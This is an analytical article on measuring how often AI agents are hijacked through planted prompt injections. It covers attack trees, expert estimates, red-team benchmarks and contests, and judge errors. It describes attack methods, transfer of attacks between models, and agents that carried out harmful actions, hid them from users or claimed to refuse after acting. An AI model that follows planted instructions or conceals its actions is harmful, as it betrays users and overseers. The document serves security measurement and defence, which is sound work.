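Schneier recommended having colleagues add attacks to a tree, perhaps over months, but conceded that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Leaving out a route at an OR always makes the result too low. The tree for the email assistant has such a gap. In the phishing emails that Barracuda found, hidden text could lead an assistant to present a malicious message as legitimate. That attack needs no mail tool and doesn't pass through the outgoing filter. If the model followed such instructions 2% of the time, an email would mislead the assistant 1.44% of the time, nearly seven times the chance the tree gives for stealing the document. The gap doesn't affect the tree's estimate for stealing the document, but that estimate would be far too low as the chance of any hijack.

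Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term, an extra probability for all the routes nobody modelled. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their models probably omit some routes, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity. Evidence for a better value would probably be hard to find, since anyone who knew the missing routes would add them to the model. Murray and colleagues also point out that breaking a problem into finer steps can make the estimate worse. An expert asked whether an attacker will get in can draw on experience of attacks by any route, whereas one asked about a particular method will consider only that method.

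### Low, moderate and high for OpenClaw

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) avoids doubtful probabilities by assessing agents using attack trees with ratings of low, moderate or high. The paper tries this method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. In its scenario, a developer who runs an online booking service lets OpenClaw answer customer emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer wants other customers' records.

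The attacker has to achieve two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out. For each route to an objective, the analyst rates the attacker's skill against the skill the route requires, then rates how likely the route is to work despite existing safeguards. A lookup table combines the two ratings. Each objective gets the rating of its most likely route, and the whole attack gets the rating of the less likely objective. A final table combines the attack's rating with the damage to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

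With OpenClaw's default settings, the theft of customer records scores 9. Running the agent's commands in a sealed container with no network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send data out by email or in its chat replies. Restricting whom it can email and cleaning its replies lowers the score to 3. Manipulation of the model stays rated high throughout, because the agent is supposed to read customer emails.

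Van hamme and colleagues chose ratings because they rely on expert judgement for likelihoods, and coarse scales limit how much difference one person's judgement can make. Anyone can inspect and dispute the rating on each step. The method would also accept probabilities, and they suggest that data from tests or operating logs could improve the ratings. The ratings were enough for deciding which safeguard to add, because an analyst could see without reliable percentages that the container left other ways out.

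But like CVSS scores, the ratings can't be used to estimate how many hijacks to expect. A route with no applicable safeguard gets a high chance of working, even if the model rarely follows planted instructions. The rules for combining ratings also lose information. At an AND, two independent objectives with a 50% chance each have a 25% chance of both succeeding, yet two moderate ratings still make a moderate one. That would be right only if the objectives always succeeded or failed together, so the rule tends to overstate the risk. At an OR, the rule can understate it. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give the attacker a 65% chance of finding one that works, yet ten low ratings still make a low one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that several moderate routes may add up to more risk than the score shows, and recommend examining all the feasible routes as well as the easiest.

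### Asking experts for the numbers

If nobody has measured the probability of a step, an analyst can ask experts to estimate it. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, have developed a detailed procedure for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Their work covers criminals and governments that use AI to attack others, so it is relevant to hijacking only as a test of the method.

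They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They split the chance of success into broad steps, such as gaining access and running malicious code, and asked experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one had worked. They decided against a full attack tree of a typical network because data on particular networks is sparse and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

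The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine models, in which criminals hold a small firm's data to ransom. For each of ten steps or quantities, the experts considered AI systems at five levels of ability, defined by the hardest test task a system could solve. At each level, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each round required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts.

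The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Even so, the ranges for single steps could be wide. The team estimated a 50% chance that the criminals would manage to run their code without AI help, with a range from 20% to 90%, and noted that the source material was weak. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure for unassisted attackers and gave a figure for AI-assisted ones that was only a third of it.

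The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the model's.

Nobody has checked these estimates against outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they note in their methodology paper that two methods can agree and both be wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether security experts' probabilities are well calibrated. The closest this project comes is a comparison of its nine experts with each other. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain, and so should give a wider range. The team measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, where 1 would be a perfect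 match and 0 no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38, so some experts seem to have had little sense of when they were likely to be wrong. But an expert could score well while the whole group was far from the truth, or score badly by being the only one who was right.

In a small test of its review process, the team gave one expert twelve probabilities, including three it had deliberately falsified and supported with false reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the expert knew that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. The team had raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, and the expert called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. An expert who can spot an implausible number may still be unable to tell 50% from 60%, and an error of that size at each of five steps in a chain would change the result by a factor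 of about 2.5.

Some steps in a hijacking are easier to measure than those in a ransomware attack. Ransomware criminals rarely publicise their failed attacks, so outsiders can't count how often each step works. But the owner of an email assistant can send it harmless test instructions and count how often the model follows them. Experts would then only have to estimate the steps that the owner can't test.

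### Finding the step that matters most

Defenders of attack trees reply that a tree is useful even if its final number is unreliable. Schneier used trees to compare attacks and test countermeasures. His tree for the email encryption program PGP showed that the length of encryption keys, a subject of debate, hardly mattered when an attacker could record the user's keystrokes instead. Murray and colleagues similarly want their models to identify the bottlenecks where a defence would help most and the estimates most worth improving.

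Halving any of the five figures in the email assistant's tree halves the result, so multiplication alone doesn't show which step matters most. But some figures could change more than others. The chance that the message arrives is already 90%, so it could rise by at most a ninth. The chance that the model follows the instruction could be several times higher than 2%, which makes it the figure to measure first. To reduce the risk, the owner could remove the tool's permission to send documents, which cuts the probability of this route to zero however likely the model is to follow the instruction.

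The reply is weaker when the choice between steps depends on the doubtful numbers. An owner might pay for a better filter that misses 15% of attacks instead of 30%, expecting to halve the risk. If the texts that fool the model are among those the new filter still misses, the risk stays the same. Across the nine scenarios in the SaferAI models, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. An attack tree that omits routes can also mislead the owner about priorities. For example, removing an assistant's permission to send documents doesn't stop it from telling its user that a phishing email is safe.

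## What have red-team tests of agents found?

For the email assistant, the first thing to measure is how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction. Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, measure this by planting instructions and counting how often the agent follows them. Their published success rates range from zero to more than 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in where the testers got their attacks.

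### Fixed attacks, adapted attacks and competitions

A fixed benchmark is a published set of tasks and attacks that anyone can run against any agent. The best known is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack, and gives the agent tools for working in each. Every test case pairs a legitimate request, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task planted in data that the agent reads while handling the request. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. A run takes little besides computing time, and the results are easy to compare because every agent faces the same attacks. But developers can train their models on the published attacks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think that the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families have probably had such training.

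Testers can instead develop attacks tailored to the agent, which shows how well it resists someone who has studied it. A better team might still succeed more often against the same agent. Developing these attacks takes skilled people, or an automated attacker that makes many calls to a model. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, covers only two models on one of its sets of tasks because of the cost.

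In a public competition, organisers offer prizes and let anyone attack. Hundreds of people try more ideas than one team would, and the organisers can reuse the successful attacks in later tests. But participants decide which models to attack and how long to keep trying, so the effort is uneven. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are especially useful now that models increasingly resist known attacks.

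### How 11% became 81%

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published a direct comparison of fixed and adapted attacks. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best-performing models on AgentDojo. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so an attack that worked only on the first group would have scored badly. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, which the team hadn't used while writing them.

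Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the model stayed the same while the attacks changed. The 11% was a fair measure of how well the model resisted one known attack, but as an estimate of a skilled attacker's chance of success, it was too low by a factor of seven.

CAISI also found that an average over different attacker tasks can mislead. It fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more damaging tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address, then looked at five tasks separately. These ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often and others far less. Running the malicious program succeeded often and would have serious consequences, while the theft of files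 succeeded less often but would do great harm. The average gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand, so it can't be multiplied by a typical loss to estimate the expected loss.

When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. But all 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of the cases, so the chance of success must have differed greatly from case to case.

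### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest, in late 2025 on a platform belonging to the security firm Gray Swan. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and didn't know which of the 13 models they were attacking. They made roughly 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prize money came to less than $5 per success, but that excludes the cost of building the scenarios and running the models.

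Earlier contests used the same approach. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports a $10,000 prize pool for attacks on a simulated email assistant. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* challenge, in March and April 2025, offered $171,800 for attacks on agents by both their users and outsiders. Gray Swan reported success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model.

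In 18 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as shopping or healthcare. In 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The published hijacking rates by model, which leave out four pilot scenarios, range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the remaining 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

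An attack in the Arena succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its reply. A program checked the first condition, and a language model judged the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about half of those. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, and it passed the second check in about a quarter of those. The 16% and 2% figures cover all hijacks, hidden or not. By that measure, Gemini was hijacked about eight times as often as Claude, compared with seventeen times by the headline rates.

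More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

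Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The lower rate for coding may reflect the test design rather than safer agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real sessions but simulated parts of the others, and they suspect that the real sessions looked more like the models' safety training. The order also varied by model. Unlike in the overall results, attacks on Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when the models operated a computer (16.2% and 1.1%) than when they used tools (8.9% and 0.6%). A buyer who wants an agent to operate a web browser would therefore learn little from the average over all three settings.

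### A steady yield

For every model, even the most resistant, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes didn't become rarer during the contest, as they would have if participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit, so more attempts would probably have produced more successes.

The steady yield is weaker evidence that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a lightly edited copy of a successful attack counted again. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. For some models the yield rose for a while, apparently when participants discovered an attack they could reuse. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. The 3% rate therefore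 partly reflects the habits of a few dozen people, and a different group could have produced a different rate.

### What happened when the attacks ran again

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They reran each attack on the model it had originally worked on, the other contest models and two additional models.

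Many attacks failed when repeated on the same model. The agent's behaviour is partly random, and an attack needed only one success to enter the collection, so some had succeeded by chance. During the contest, each attack ran only once per model, so nobody knows how reliable most of the 8,648 successes were. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would give more robust results.

In the reruns, at least half of the collected attacks on each Claude and GPT model worked again. If every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5% chance of working, only about one in 200 would have done so. A few texts must therefore have worked much of the time and nearly all the rest hardly ever, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rates.

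The yearly formula should use the success rate of the attacks that agents actually receive, but a contest rate also includes rough drafts and failed experiments. A criminal who has found a text that works will send it to many people, and if their agents resemble the one in the test, its chance of success could be closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

Successful attacks also transferred between models, mostly from harder targets to easier ones. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier targets, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked between 25% and 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Participants could adapt a successful attack for use on another model during the contest, which may have inflated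 these figures but wouldn't easily explain why the transfer was so one-sided.

This means that practising on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one. But an attack that beats the strongest model threatens most of the others, so firms that use different models can still be hijacked by the same text. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, puts the rate of transfer between models in that challenge at 15% to 50%. The same attack may also work on agents in different fields. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a 2026 contest that the cloud computing company ran with UC Berkeley, in which a meaningful share of the 1,433 winning attacks didn't depend on the agent's field.

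When the researchers combined attacks from all sources, success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates don't describe an average attack, because the collection contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and most came from easier targets. It has 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At least 22 of the roughly 67 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the reruns came from those 44. Claude Opus 4.5 would have looked more vulnerable if the collection had included more attacks developed against Claude.

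### An upper bound on what?

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not real-world frequencies, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters and ran most models without the extended reasoning that many can do before answering. In the reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 35% of the time without this reasoning and 30% with it.

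The bound is persuasive when the attacker is a stranger who sends one email to an unfamiliar assistant. It doesn't hold for every attacker, because the rate averages over beginners and experts, and the best texts succeeded far more often than average in the reruns. Attackers also had to hide the hijack, which lowered the rates. And the contest didn't test the extra opportunities an attacker has when the conversation can continue over several turns.

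### Harder tasks and agents that do nothing

Li and colleagues calculate that AgentDojo's 97 tasks take only about 3.5 steps on average, and that just 6 require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The data the agent reads also rarely contains instructions it ought to follow. A defence can therefore do well by making the agent keep to its original plan and ignore every instruction it finds, but such a defence would often be useless in practice. For example, a shopping site may tell the agent to fetch a login code from the user's inbox, and the agent has to comply to finish the purchase.

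AgentDyn, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built in response, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, the code-sharing site GitHub and everyday chores. The tasks average about seven steps, and each requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds along the way. *AutoDojo* classifies 42 of the 60 tasks as leaving the action or its details open. Attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly add text, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

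Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, stopped almost all attacks on AgentDojo while leaving the agent useful. On AgentDyn no attack succeeded, but the agent didn't complete any tasks either. Testers therefore need to report the task completion rate alongside the attack success rate, since a low attack success rate is only useful if the agent can still do its job.

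Li and colleagues also wrote adaptive attacks for three newer models. The success rate rose from 0.9% with the standard attack to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1. Both increases are much smaller than CAISI's, from 11% to 81%. Newer models may be harder to attack, but Li and colleagues think research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences. Results from the Arena support their view, since participants found attacks on both models that worked at least half the time when repeated, although they had more information about their targets. The 3.0% is therefore better read as a result for one set of attacks than as a limit on what attackers could achieve.

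### The same tests on current models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for fixed attacks. The company ran its new model, Beam, and ten other open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using its own agent software and the same standard attack throughout. It then repeated the tests with a short added instruction telling the agent to treat whatever its tools return as data. The table gives the success rates for five of the models.

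| Model | AgentDojo tasks | With added instruction | AgentDyn tasks | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The added instruction cut the attack success rate against Inkling on the AgentDojo tasks by a factor of about forty, although the model hadn't changed. The rate therefore depends on the whole agent, including its standing instructions. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the rates for Beam and Muse Glimmer were level on AgentDojo but far apart on AgentDyn.

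Reflection AI points out that a model that was never hijacked in these tests could still have a failure rate above zero. Each model faced 949 attacks on the AgentDojo tasks. Even if the cases were independent, a model with a true hijack rate of 0.3% would have about a 6% chance of resisting all of them. Every case also used the same attack, which the company describes as non-adaptive.

Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that can make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found a working attack in most of the scenarios. A reader could not have inferred this from the 3.1% result on the fixed benchmark. Because Shade had trained against Claude models, Reflection AI advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models.

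### Attacks selected on a stand-in

Some testers develop attacks against one agent and then run them unchanged against others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, simulating more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 fields of work. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to hijack a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and the researchers kept only the attacks that worked. The project took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months and $120,000 in model fees, but other teams can now run the tests for much less.

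Across eight agents, the success rate of the 1,998 hijacking attacks ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's agent software running Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are much higher than the Arena's, largely because the Arena's rates include every failed attempt, while Chen and colleagues began with attacks that had already succeeded once. Their attackers could also tamper with the agent's tools and add-ons. This takes more access than sending an email, and it worked more often than planting text in ordinary data.

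The results again depended on the agent software as well as the model. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. The type of task mattered even more. Attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded 56.0% of the time in coding tasks and never in research tasks, so its average of 25.2% would change with the mix of tasks.

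Using GPT-5.1 as the stand-in probably affected the ranking, because attacks that work on it may work better on its close relative GPT-5.2 than on a Claude model. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, had a rate of only 28.5% in the same software as GPT-5.2. The attacks may have suited it less well, or it may have been less able to complete the attacker's tasks. A weak agent's low rate can rise when its developer makes it more capable.

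Chen and colleagues judged whether an attack succeeded by checking what had changed in the simulated services. This caught cases where an agent carried out the harmful action and then replied that it refused to do it. A tester who read only the replies would have counted those cases as failed attacks.

### New rounds, new scenarios

Gray Swan has run more Arena rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection AI says the scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files, taking over a system or moving money.

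Repeating the contest keeps the attacks and models current, but it makes trends hard to measure. If the success rate falls from one round to the next, the models may have improved, the scenarios may have become harder, or the best participants may have stayed away. Running old attacks on new models removes some of this uncertainty. Attacks from the first contest, when rerun, succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

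Beam is also taking part in a three-week public contest that pays for successful attacks on agents in the software that customers use. This should be more realistic than testing a model with its vendor's filters switched off, although the participants will still be people the organisers invited to attack.

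## When can an attack success rate be read as a probability?

An attack success rate is one count divided by another, so it can describe a test accurately without indicating how often other attacks would succeed. Reading it as a probability means applying it to attacks nobody has tried, which only makes sense if the testers specify which attacks they mean. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies often leave this out. They say a success rate estimates a probability only if a threat model specifies what counts as success, what goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and the conditions attackers work under, such as what they know and can access.

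For the email assistant, success could mean that a private document reaches an outside address. 70% of attacks could aim to steal contracts and 30% to steal passwords, and the attacker could be a stranger who sends one email and never sees the assistant's reply. With these choices fixed, the chance that an attack drawn from this population succeeds is a definite number that a test can estimate.

### Coherence and validity

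Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The earlier medical trial with unequal follow-up fails this requirement. Measurement validity means the test measures the probability that the threat model defines. A trial with equal follow-up can still lack measurement validity if its patients don't resemble the people who will take the drug, or if the researchers record deaths wrongly. In a red-team test, the attempts take the place of the patients, and a program or language model called a judge usually records the outcomes.

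An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much a failure of coherence can matter. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods with simply asking the model for the forbidden content, but it gave each jailbreak about 50 chances per request and the plain request only one. On Llama 2 7B, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 160 plain requests 50 chances each, with the model's randomness turned up, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra chances.

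### What carries over from jailbreaks

All their detailed examples are jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request, while an agent facing a hijack has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the data around it. A threat model for hijacking therefore also has to specify the user's task and where the attacker's text appears. The requirements of coherence and validity are the same for hijacking, but there are more ways to fail them.

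Deciding what counts as success is often easier for hijacking than for harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from Chu's study with OpenAI's usage policy. They found one request that the model clearly couldn't answer without breaking the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something. In a hijacking test, a program can usually check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

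The attacker's task must still be something the user wouldn't want. This is hardest to ensure when the attacker's task closely resembles the user's, as in the benchmark *On Task, Off Track* (2026). Three experts checked samples of its attack targets and confirmed that 98.0% of those for agents, and 91.3% of those for text-only tasks, introduced an error. Targets that introduce no error would therefore distort its results for agents only slightly, though some of the errors may be trivial.

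### Attempts are not a random sample

Testers can't sample future attacks the way a pollster samples voters, because no list of future attacks exists. Instead, they write attacks themselves, train a program to write them, or invite the public to submit them. In the Arena, a participant who tried one approach a thousand times added a thousand attempts to the data. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their success rates for different attack strategies, but they left the data as it was because they saw no clearly right way to correct it.

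The earlier example, with 99 crude attacks for every skilled one, weighted each type's success rate by its share of incoming attacks. A contest can't supply those weights because its participants choose their attacks differently than criminals do.

Gray Swan tried to give the attacker realistic conditions when it tested Beam. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan collected 85 real agent sessions and planted text only where an arbitrary outsider could plausibly have put it. It then replayed each session up to that point on the model under test. But a model can behave unexpectedly when it continues a session recorded with a different model, so the same session and planted text may suit one model better than another.

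Effort can also differ between targets. In the Arena, participants made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Extra attempts don't raise a success rate unless participants learn from them, but they can if participants do. The organisers shuffled the order of the unnamed models for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.5% to 8.5%. It could explain a smaller gap, because the number of attackers doesn't show where the few most skilled participants spent their time.

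### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real successes and can pass failed attacks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate it will report on average:

**reported rate = true rate × share of successes it catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it passes**

Suppose that 1% of attacks on the email assistant succeed, and that the judge recognizes all of them but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. The reported rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, or about 3%. This is about three times the true rate, even though the judge is right about 98% of attempts, because there are 99 failures for every success. The same judge distorts the rate little when attacks succeed often.

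| True rate | Reported rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 34% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 85% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 98% |

Judge errors therefore matter most for the agents that resist attacks best. They also build up over repeated attempts. If the judge's errors are independent and an agent resists 100 attacks in a row, there is an 87% chance that the judge will wrongly count at least one of them as a success.

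Audits of judges have produced very different results. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, used one judge to build its set of attacks and another for the final results. The researchers checked equal numbers of each judge's reported successes and failures against the record of what the agent had done. They agreed with the first judge 94% of the time and with the second 98%, and in every disagreement the judge had reported a success that didn't happen. So about 12% of the first judge's reported successes were wrong, and about 4% of the second's. The share of reported successes that are wrong would probably be higher for an agent that attacks rarely beat, as in the table.

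Automated judges seem to do much worse at assessing jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only about 22% of cases. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful responses from the rest. These results overstate how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because the researchers left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Even so, in one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate came last once the researchers corrected for responses wrongly marked as harmful.

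These results probably don't apply to most hijacking tests, because judging whether a tool call happened should be easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. Only two of the Arena's 41 scenarios relied entirely on a language model to judge success. Dziemian and colleagues based the pass mark for the language model's concealment check on earlier contests and didn't tune it on data from this one.

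Asking the same judge again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the correctness of each answer ten times. In the main comparison, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

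A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate, but the error rates must be estimated precisely. Suppose people check 200 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly counted four as successes. The best estimate of that error rate is 2%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. A reported attack success rate of 3% could then reflect a true rate anywhere from zero to 2.4%. To measure success rates below 1%, testers need either a very large audit or people to check every reported success.

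### Thousands of copies

Developers often collect successful attacks and train their agents to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent. They used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by receiving a reward for each success. On 560 test cases from AgentDyn, PISmith hijacked the small model Qwen3-4B at least once in 69% of cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it at least once in 33% of cases and collected 4,282.

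The researchers then used the same method to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo cases. The most effective of the three succeeded in 19 cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 11 against the other copy.

Their explanation is that an attacker rewarded for success finds a trick that works and keeps rewording it. Both programs also encouraged variety, but measured it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied their measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To check the explanation, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by strategy and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or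 fell after the early rounds. An attacker that the team rewarded for new strategies reached about 0.6.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) concludes that a vendor's "thousands of successful attacks" may be the same attack many times over. The evidence supports this more as a warning than as a measurement. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but apart from the comparison described above, the results differed by only one or two cases out of 40, which could easily be chance. Zorz also notes that the team chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them. In addition, a language model rated the strategies, and it can misjudge them just as it can misjudge success.

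A defence can also look better than it is if some of the test attacks are near copies of those used to develop it. *CounterSteer* (2026), which describes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, reports that 12 of 52 web-page test samples differed from a development template only by letter case or a single space. It therefore gives separate results for the other 40.

### How much do 270,000 attempts tell us?

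Repeated attacks add less information than new ones. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the standard formula to red-team tests:

**effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here n is the number of attempts and m is the average number of attempts in a cluster, such as a set of rewordings of one attack. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different clusters) to 1 (identical). For 1,000 attempts in clusters of 25, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 294, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to 40. For rewordings of an attack on an agent, the correlation is somewhere between 0 and 1, because the agent's behaviour is partly random.

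Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents using tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Treating every attempt as independent gives an interval about that narrow. For the contest's overall rate, the same method gives a margin of 0.07 percentage points. But the 50 most active participants averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each. When each participant's attempts form a cluster and the clusters differ this much in size, the cluster size m should be the size of the cluster that a typical attempt belongs to, which is at least 4,200 here. If results from the same participant had a correlation of 0.05, an illustrative figure, the 271,588 attempts would provide about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. The margin would be about fourteen times wider, or roughly one percentage point.

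Testers can calculate better intervals by using a standard error that accounts for clusters, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. The software library *evalci* (2026) gets a similar result by resampling whole clusters. For the Arena, resampling would mean repeatedly drawing 464 participants at random, allowing repeats, and recording how much the success rate varies. Small tests need more care. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should across different sample sizes.

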